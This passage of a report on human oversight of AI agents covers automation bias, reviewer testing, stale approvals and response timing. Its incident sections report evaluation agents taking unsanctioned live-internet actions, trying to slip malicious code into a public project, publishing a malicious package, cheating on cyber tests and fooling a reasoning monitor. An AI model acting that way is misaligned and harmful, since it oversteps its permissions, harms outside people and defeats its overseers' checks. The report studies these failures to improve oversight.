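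Checking some unflagged cases is therefore worthwhile. If the team reserved 20 of its 100 hourly checks for random unflagged cases, and about two harmful decisions an hour were going unflagged, it would find one or two of them in a forty-hour week. That is too few to protect the people affected, but enough to show the agency that its score misses some harmful decisions.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports this with a simulation of the main US food-assistance programme. By default, the simulation assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. If either figure drops to 60 per cent, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors, and adding ordinary review of other cases raises that to 24 or 25. Reviewing only flagged cases would bring just 21 jurisdictions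 to the target even if the AI flagged every detectable error, so in this simulation adding ordinary review helps more than perfect flagging.

Selecting cases for review also tends to send people the ones they find hardest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When shown the model's suggestions, they adopted 77 per cent of the correct ones and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29 per cent of the time. If the agency's reviewers deferred as often, the last column of the table would be the realistic one.

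### Automation bias

This kind of deference is called automation bias. It can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Giving reviewers more time does not necessarily correct the bias.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

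Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the physicians the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20).

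That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the fall was probably steeper in the cases with flawed advice. The physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

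*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which suggests that how often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on its type. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors in four of the seven that counted towards the results. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

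Beck and colleagues also required a randomly chosen half of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Many approval screens create the same imbalance by requiring a written reason to reject but only one click to approve. An agency could remove it by also requiring a reason for a random share of approvals, or by sending rejected cases to someone else for correction.

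*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online workers, found that people followed an AI's wrong labels more often when it gave written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant passages did not have this effect. An agent that writes a fluent paragraph in support of each suspension may therefore get more approvals even if its decisions are no better.

### What makes reviewers better

Warnings can improve how physicians review AI recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage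 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects, but physicians could at least use the traffic light to decide which cases to check more closely. The traffic light would have been little use if the three rating models had made the same mistake as the AI they were rating.

Court staff do similar checks when a debt collector asks for judgment against someone who has not responded to the lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that gave reviewers citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by over a quarter. This result narrows Romanchuk and Bondar's warning about automated signals, because a tool can raise *H* if it takes reviewers to the evidence faster, rather than encouraging them to skip it as a green tick does.

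All these experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the AI was wrong so often. Errors made up 30 per cent of the mammogram suggestions that counted and half or more of the recommendations in the physician trials and the emissions task. A deployed agent might be wrong once in a hundred decisions, and people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for target objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, but its reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them.

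### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to know how to do the work themselves, but automation takes away their practice. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem among industrial operators. Those who only monitor a process gradually lose the skills they need to run it, yet they must take over when the situation is unusual and difficult.

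Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the decline.

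The evidence on language models is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports warnings that trainees who rely on a model for answers may never learn to reason independently, but these come largely from viewpoint and survey papers. The mechanism is still plausible enough to plan for. A caseworker who spent ten years deciding claims can probably spot a strange suspension in three minutes, while a successor who has only approved an agent's decisions may need ten, or may miss the problem. The agency can slow this loss of skill by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's answer, which also gives it an independent check on the agent.

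### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required of them. He argued that the policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because an official can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The policies also shift responsibility towards that human and away from the people who chose the algorithm.

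Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. The legitimising effect of human review is difficult to measure because it is hard to know how many flawed systems governments would have abandoned without that reassurance. There is much stronger evidence that people often fail as overseers, including from the experiments since 2022.

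Researchers who want to preserve human oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. They then specify what makes oversight effective. An overseer whose job is to catch errors needs detectable errors, the ability to recognise them, and an intervention that works. The organisation has to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities. They also distinguish catching errors from taking over when the AI fails, and from the harder goal of a human and an AI performing better together than either would alone.

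The disagreement is therefore mainly about what should happen when an organisation cannot meet the conditions. Green's objection is much weaker if the organisation must show that it meets them before the agent starts work, but he is right if it treats them as a checklist to fill in after buying the system. The EU's AI Act falls between these cases because it requires effective oversight but sets no minimum performance for overseers.

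### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

Agents are harder to review than single predictions because a reviewer may have to judge a long series of actions as well as the result. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology team testing how well agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. The team set the agents tasks and then examined their outputs and logs, rather than watching them continuously.

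In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's average happened to be close to the others', so the agent's final numbers fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of its output. The team found the shortcut when they examined how the agent had worked, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer.

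Reading the agent's records can take a reviewer a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An explanation written by the agent is shorter but can be inaccurate or incomplete.

The lead researcher in the laboratory had a better method for some tasks. When an agent classified the leg movements of a walking fly, he plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Reading the plot took seconds, but it depended on his knowledge of how flies walk. The plot could also look plausible even if an agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

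Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, observe what it does, control it and intervene in time. In the products they studied, builders had put most effort into intervention, often because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But a pause button doesn't help much if the user can't tell when to press it. Their fieldwork covers one laboratory and gives no failure rates, but it shows that even experts who were looking for mistakes needed more than the final output to find them.

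### Activity that nobody reviews

Reviewers cannot catch problems in activity they never see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined monitoring inside AI companies for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It does not estimate how much agent activity went unreviewed.

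METR separately studied traffic from the agents that OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 and on models that match or exceed it. In October, it estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of this traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The system therefore could not monitor the remaining 6 to 25 per cent. People could have examined no more than the eligible share, and probably examined far less, since companies use software for most monitoring at this scale.

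Monitoring coverage, detection rate and reviewers' correction rate can each look respectable when reported alone, but the share of harmful actions stopped is the product of all three. If monitoring covers 85 per cent of an agent's activity and flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions it covers, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those flagged, the system stops 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 54 per cent, of harmful actions.

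### Testing whether review is real

The most direct way to test whether reviewers examine decisions is to plant errors. The organisation inserts decisions it knows to be wrong among the real ones, counts how many the reviewers catch, and ensures that none of the planted decisions takes effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how to design such a test, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model reviewed draft financial briefs that each contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or an outdated period. The correct answers came from published accounts.

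Reviewers' scores depend on which errors the organisation plants. If the reviewers resemble Beck and colleagues' workers, they will catch 82 per cent of swapped digits but only 31 per cent of misapplied rules, so an organisation can get a good score by planting typing mistakes. Frequent planted errors also keep reviewers more alert, so the score may overstate how many rare, real errors they catch. Small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who finds all ten planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

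Override rates are cheaper, because the organisation already has the data. A rate near zero can mean a good agent or an empty review, and a higher rate is not necessarily better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, separates corrective overrides, in which a person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental ones, in which the person rejects correct advice. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong:

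| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 40 | 3 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 10 | 47 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors remaining after review | 20 | 94 |

Reviewer B has the same override rate as reviewer A but leaves more errors than the 50 that would have remained without review. Beck and colleagues' experiment provides a milder, real example. The workers who had to supply corrections overrode the AI less often but were slightly more accurate overall (68 per cent against 66) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. To interpret an override rate, the organisation needs someone to independently establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including some the reviewer approved. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of individual skill should measure whether people leave correct output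 alone as well as whether they catch errors.

A minimum time per case prevents the worst abuses, such as approving a benefits file in four seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read it. Above that minimum, time spent is a poor measure of review quality. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not, though those who spent longest on the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The court reviewers became more accurate as they became faster. A reviewer can also meet the minimum by opening a case and answering email until the time is up.

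A minimum review time may be useful mainly because it forces the organisation to confront how many reviewers it needs. If the benefits agency requires three minutes per case and keeps its five reviewers, 900 unreviewed decisions will pile up every hour. The agency must then hire 45 more reviewers, stop claiming that a human reviews every decision, or slow the agent to 100 decisions an hour.

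## Review that comes too late

A reviewer with enough time and skill can still fail by reviewing at the wrong moment. An organisation may examine a system properly, approve it, and keep relying on that approval after the system has changed, or nobody may examine an action until it has taken effect. Both happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Outdated approvals caused accidents long before AI, and the best-known study of them concerns a space shuttle.

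### How an approval goes stale

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they looked for an explanation, concluded that the remaining margin was sufficient, and approved the next flight. They increasingly compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design.

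The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation gradually come to accept a departure from their own standards because it has not yet caused a disaster, and they can do so without breaking any rules. Vaughan found that the shuttle's engineers and managers had mostly followed the review procedures, which is partly why nobody inside saw the problem building. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example. On one flight the gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only at a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were never supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

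Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more general mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation has to keep its costs down, keep the workload bearable and avoid accidents. Managers press for savings and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures tend to move the organisation closer to an accident. People regularly see when costs or workload get too high, but they often discover the safety limit only by crossing it. Backup safeguards can make that limit even harder to see. If a clerk skips a check and a colleague catches the error, the clerk comes to think that skipping the check is harmless.

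With AI, procedures that were once safe can also become inadequate without anyone changing them. Suppose a benefits agency approves an AI agent in January and still follows the same procedures in December. In the meantime, the supplier has replaced the underlying model with a more capable one, and the IT department has connected the agent to two more databases. The agency hasn't lowered its standards, but the January approval now covers a system that no one has examined. While Vaughan's engineers needed to return to their original standard, the agency needs to reconsider its approval when nothing has gone wrong, and few people have a reason to ask for that.

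### How often to review

The speed of AI progress gives a rough idea of how long an approval lasts. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. At that rate, if reviews are *t* months apart, the best models' time horizon grows between them by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time since 2023 of about 131 days, which implies slower growth.

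| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 6.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

The length of the tasks that AI systems can do therefore grows about tenfold between yearly reviews and about threefold between half-yearly ones. This estimate seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put yearly growth somewhere between 8 and 13 times. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, but an error that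 affects every model equally cancels out when models are compared. METR may also have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Tests on hour-long tasks are weak evidence about an agent that can work for ten hours, since it can take many more actions and reach more systems before anyone checks its work, though an agent that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The table describes the best available models, so it applies to the benefits agency only if the agency's supplier keeps the agent up to date.

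Reviews also take time to carry out. If a yearly review takes three months to finish, the organisation is relying on 15-month-old evidence just before the next result arrives. At the faster rate, task length would have grown 18-fold by then. Specialists with good access face the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published it 113 days later, on 5 November, and task length would have doubled about once in that time at the faster rate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

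Fixed dates are a crude way to schedule reviews, because a system can change completely in a week or stay the same for a year. The EU's AI Act instead requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and had it assessed at the outset. This avoids unnecessary reviews, but it depends on somebody noticing the change and judging it substantial. An agency could combine the two methods by giving each approval an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a new model, a new permission or a surprising test result. The system would stop on expiry unless its owner renewed the approval.

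Frequent renewal isn't enough by itself, since NASA reviewed the shuttle before every flight. The reviewer needs to ask whether the original reasons for approval still hold, so the approval has to state them clearly enough for someone else to test. For example, it should say "Internet access is acceptable because the model cannot carry out a long attack", which a later test can refute, rather than "Internet access is standard".

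If reviewers cannot keep up, the organisation can slow the changes down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the company's training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. By spring 2026 the company was building these environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and required each one to pass a fresh certification before returning to training. A month is a long delay for a company competing with others, but the freeze gave reviewers a fixed set of environments to review. It did not fix everything, because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

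### Detecting, deciding and stopping

When no one has reviewed an action in advance, people can prevent the harm only by being quicker than the harm. For an irreversible harm the condition is

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm),

with all four times measured from the moment the system acts, or from the end of the previous stage.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's payments accepts a forged invoice and orders a transfer of £200,000. The bank will send the money after 30 minutes and cannot recall it. An alert appears after 10 minutes, a finance manager takes 25 minutes to find out that the invoice is false, and cancelling the order takes another 5. These steps take 40 minutes in total, so the bank sends the money before the order can be cancelled. Even with an instant alert, the review and cancellation would take 30 minutes, which is still too slow. The company could press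 its manager to decide faster, at the risk of more mistakes, or it could hold every large transfer for a day. Holding transfers is usually easier, because it gives the company more time before the harm occurs, without having to speed up the alert, the review and the cancellation.

Review also has to happen before the harm even when the reviewer is slow. If the manager usually answers in 10 minutes but takes two hours at weekends, the average response time would make the arrangement look safe, although every forged invoice on a Saturday would succeed. Where the harm follows within seconds, no human can respond in time, so the organisation must either approve the action beforehand or block it automatically.

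Many harms are smaller and repeated, and the loss from them is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the total delay. Imagine that a fault makes the benefits agent wrongly suspend 20 payments an hour, day and night, and that a daily report would reveal it. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any hour, the next report comes 12 hours later on average. Managers then need 5 hours to decide on a response, and the IT department needs 1 hour to halt the agent. The total delay averages 18 hours, during which the agent wrongly suspends 360 payments.

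A report every 12 hours would help more than an instant stop button, sparing 120 households instead of 20. If a monthly audit replaced the daily report, the average delay would be 15 days and 6 hours, and the agent would suspend 7,320 payments. Poor review also lengthens the delay. If staff who read the daily report have only a 40 per cent chance of noticing the fault each day, they will miss it 1.5 times on average before they find it. That adds 36 hours and raises the number of wrongly suspended payments to 1,080.

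The multiplication treats every wrong suspension as equally bad, which makes slow review look better than it is. A household that gets its money back the next morning has been inconvenienced, but one that waits a month may have lost its home, and returning the money may not undo that.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

AISI tests what attackers could do with advanced models. To do this, it gave agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, it tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5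 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a sustained effort by a single agent to get malicious code accepted into a public software project.

Nobody was watching the evaluation for this kind of behaviour, but on the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading.

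Once the alert came, deciding and stopping together took AISI less than an hour, but detection had taken days. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the timeline of the most serious run spans 34.5 hours. AISI would have scored very well in an emergency drill that began with the alert, but such a drill would have left out nearly all of the delay.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it gives much of the credit to people outside the institute. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer's check is a standard form of prior review, because public software projects normally examine a stranger's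 code before accepting it. It worked here even though the maintainer did not know that an evaluation was under way.

The more important failure occurred before the runs began. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It already restricted network access in all its evaluations except cyber testing. It also described its configuration as common practice among evaluators, which is probably true. A whole field can normalise a risk this way, since each organisation can cite the others' practice.

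AISI writes that it did not expect behaviour of this kind or severity. Willison called it entirely unsurprising, given that the agents had unrestricted internet access and no cyber filters. AISI's own publications partly support Willison. In May, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, faster than before. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is quite different from deceiving strangers, and four days is little time to redesign an evaluation. But AISI had produced the evidence that its old judgement was out of date, and no procedure required anyone to check the judgement against that evidence.

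A modest amount of live monitoring would probably have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Someone who watched 10 of those runs at random would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 9. Watching only the first ten might have worked less well, because one agent left messages that later agents found and used. Even so, AISI could have run a small supervised trial and held the rest until someone had read the results.

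AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about nine weeks. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of the work. Someone must now justify internet access for each evaluation, where previously it was the default. This addresses the stale approval, although staff could end up giving the same justification every time. The new monitoring can flag or block an action as it happens, which cuts detection time from days to seconds for the behaviour it covers.

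Tests since the incident support the case for reviewing each new model separately. When Anthropic recreated one of its own cyber incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An evaluator who assumed that each new model would behave like the last would have overestimated harmful behaviour in Anthropic's newer models and underestimated it in OpenAI's.

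In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) applied the same diagnosis to the industry, stating that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee advanced systems. AISI offers to help write better practices but does not seek to make them mandatory.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

The break-ins during Irregular's tests were a clearer case of late review, because Anthropic learned of them only by searching old records. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident, which it had also been slow to detect, prompted the search. By Anthropic's account, staff stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day, a Thursday, identified three incidents on the Friday, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday. Although the search took only two days, it came about three months after the earliest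 incident, which dated from April.

The speed of the review made it less complete. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. The search returned about 141,000 but missed another set, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered it, because a retrospective review can only cover the transcripts on its starting list. Reviewers often have no independent way to check that list, but in this case the need to share records with an outsider provided one.

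Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests that serious incidents were few, although Claude could share blind spots with the models it was checking. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that examines models' reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident, accepting the model's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as simulated.

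Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. A random sample of one in a hundred of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six harmful runs, and a sample of one in ten would have had a 47 per cent chance. An agency can use a sample to estimate how often its agent misreads irregular wages, but it has to screen everything to catch a single catastrophic action.

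The timing condition also explains why the search could not have protected the victims. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for roughly an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The package registry's automated security removed it long before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed. Each harmful run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had many hours to act. Anthropic has since built a classifier for this purpose, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

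The search came late and could not undo the break-ins, but it still had value. The two victims that Anthropic reached could now repair their systems and limit further damage, and Anthropic could test its new safeguards against real cases and improve the next evaluation.

### Liability or prior regulation

Many legal systems deliberately rely on late review, letting people act without permission and making them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with prior regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Both give companies a reason to be careful, and which works better depends mainly on four factors.

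Liability works better than regulation when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks of its activity and the cost of reducing them. A poorly informed regulator may demand a useless precaution or overlook a cheap one, whereas a company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find the right one. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurs, while a regulator must supervise everyone. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims may never sue because they don't know who harmed them.

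Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company with assets of £10 million runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for £300,000 is worth having. But the company cannot lose more than its £10 million, so its own expected loss is only £100,000, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If victims trace the harm to the company only half the time, its expected loss drops to £50,000. Compulsory insurance would help with the limited assets if insurers could estimate the risk, but it would not help victims who never trace the harm to the company.

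Advanced AI agents meet one of Shavell's conditions for relying on liability, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. But two other conditions favour review in advance, at least for the most dangerous uses. The worst harms could exceed a developer's assets, and the summer's intrusions show how easily victims can remain unaware. Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and advance review together, since a regulator's minimum standard can cover the cases in which lawsuits deter too little, and the threat of lawsuits can encourage companies to exceed that minimum where they know better than the regulator.

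### Recalls and Waymo's robotaxis

For decades, the United States has overseen car safety largely after cars go on sale. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without the government's approval. In Europe, an authority must approve a new type of car first. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys and tests some vehicles, investigates complaints and can order a recall. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it and repair the cars for free.

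This lets new designs reach the road quickly, and regulators can concentrate on faults that actually occur. It can also be very slow. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first found the problem, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the agency had come to prefer recalls because courts upheld them more readily than new safety standards, and that there was little evidence that recalls prevented many injuries.

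Recalls of self-driving cars are more effective in one respect, because a company can correct the software in its entire fleet without waiting for owners to visit a garage. But the first correction may fail, and discovering the failure adds to the delay. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had illegally passed stopped school buses. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December.

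Waymo's record in 2026 shows both the merit and the drawback of this kind of oversight. In November several of its cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported two recalls by the end of the month, one with no repair available yet.

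In the freeway case, a regulator acted on near misses and limited the ban to the setting where they had occurred. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Still, the ban came only after several cars had made the same mistake in real traffic, and it was partly luck that the mistake did no harm. Testing the cars on simulated closures beforehand might have found the fault without putting anyone at risk.

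The case for letting the cars drive in the meantime rests on their average safety. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. According to that analysis, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, a regulator that kept the cars off the road for another year of testing would also have to count the injuries that human drivers caused on the journeys the cars would have made, again multiplying the rate by the length of the delay.

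Even if Waymo's figures are sound, an average over all driving can hide situations where the cars may be worse than people, such as freeway closures or encounters with school buses. The 270 million miles are also too few for a precise comparison of the most serious crashes. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three over that distance.

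After-the-fact oversight suits cars better than most AI agents because a crash is visible, it harms a limited number of people, and the victims or their insurers know whom to pursue. A benefits agency can look for the same features in each action its AI agent takes. It can let the agent suspend a payment and have staff review the decision the next morning, because they can restore the money and the claimant will complain if they do not. But a person should give approval before the agent closes a case and deletes the file, since the claimant might discover a mistake only after the evidence needed to correct it is gone.

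## Warnings that do not lead to a stop

Oversight can also fail when somebody notices the danger in time but the system keeps running. OpenAI's staff had three opportunities to halt the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the earliest more than six weeks beforehand. Australian officials ran an unlawful debt-recovery scheme for over four years, although government lawyers had advised against it before it began.

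### From signal to stop

A warning stops a system only if five steps succeed. Someone must notice the warning, understand it and pass it on to a person with the power to act. That person must decide to stop the system, and staff must then carry out the decision. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the system stops in about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the cases in which it should. An alarm that was always noticed would raise this only to about 66 per cent, because the other four steps could still fail.

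People often misunderstand a signal because they put it in the wrong category. Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent suddenly suspends twice as many payments as usual. If the help desk logs this as a computer fault, an engineer will check that the servers are working and close the ticket. The ticket will not reach a lawyer, who might have asked whether the agency was allowed to suspend those payments.

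An analyst who understands the signal but cannot halt the agent has to persuade a manager to halt it, and the warning tends to get milder before it reaches the manager. For example, "The agent is suspending people with irregular wages" can become "some unusual activity, which we are monitoring".

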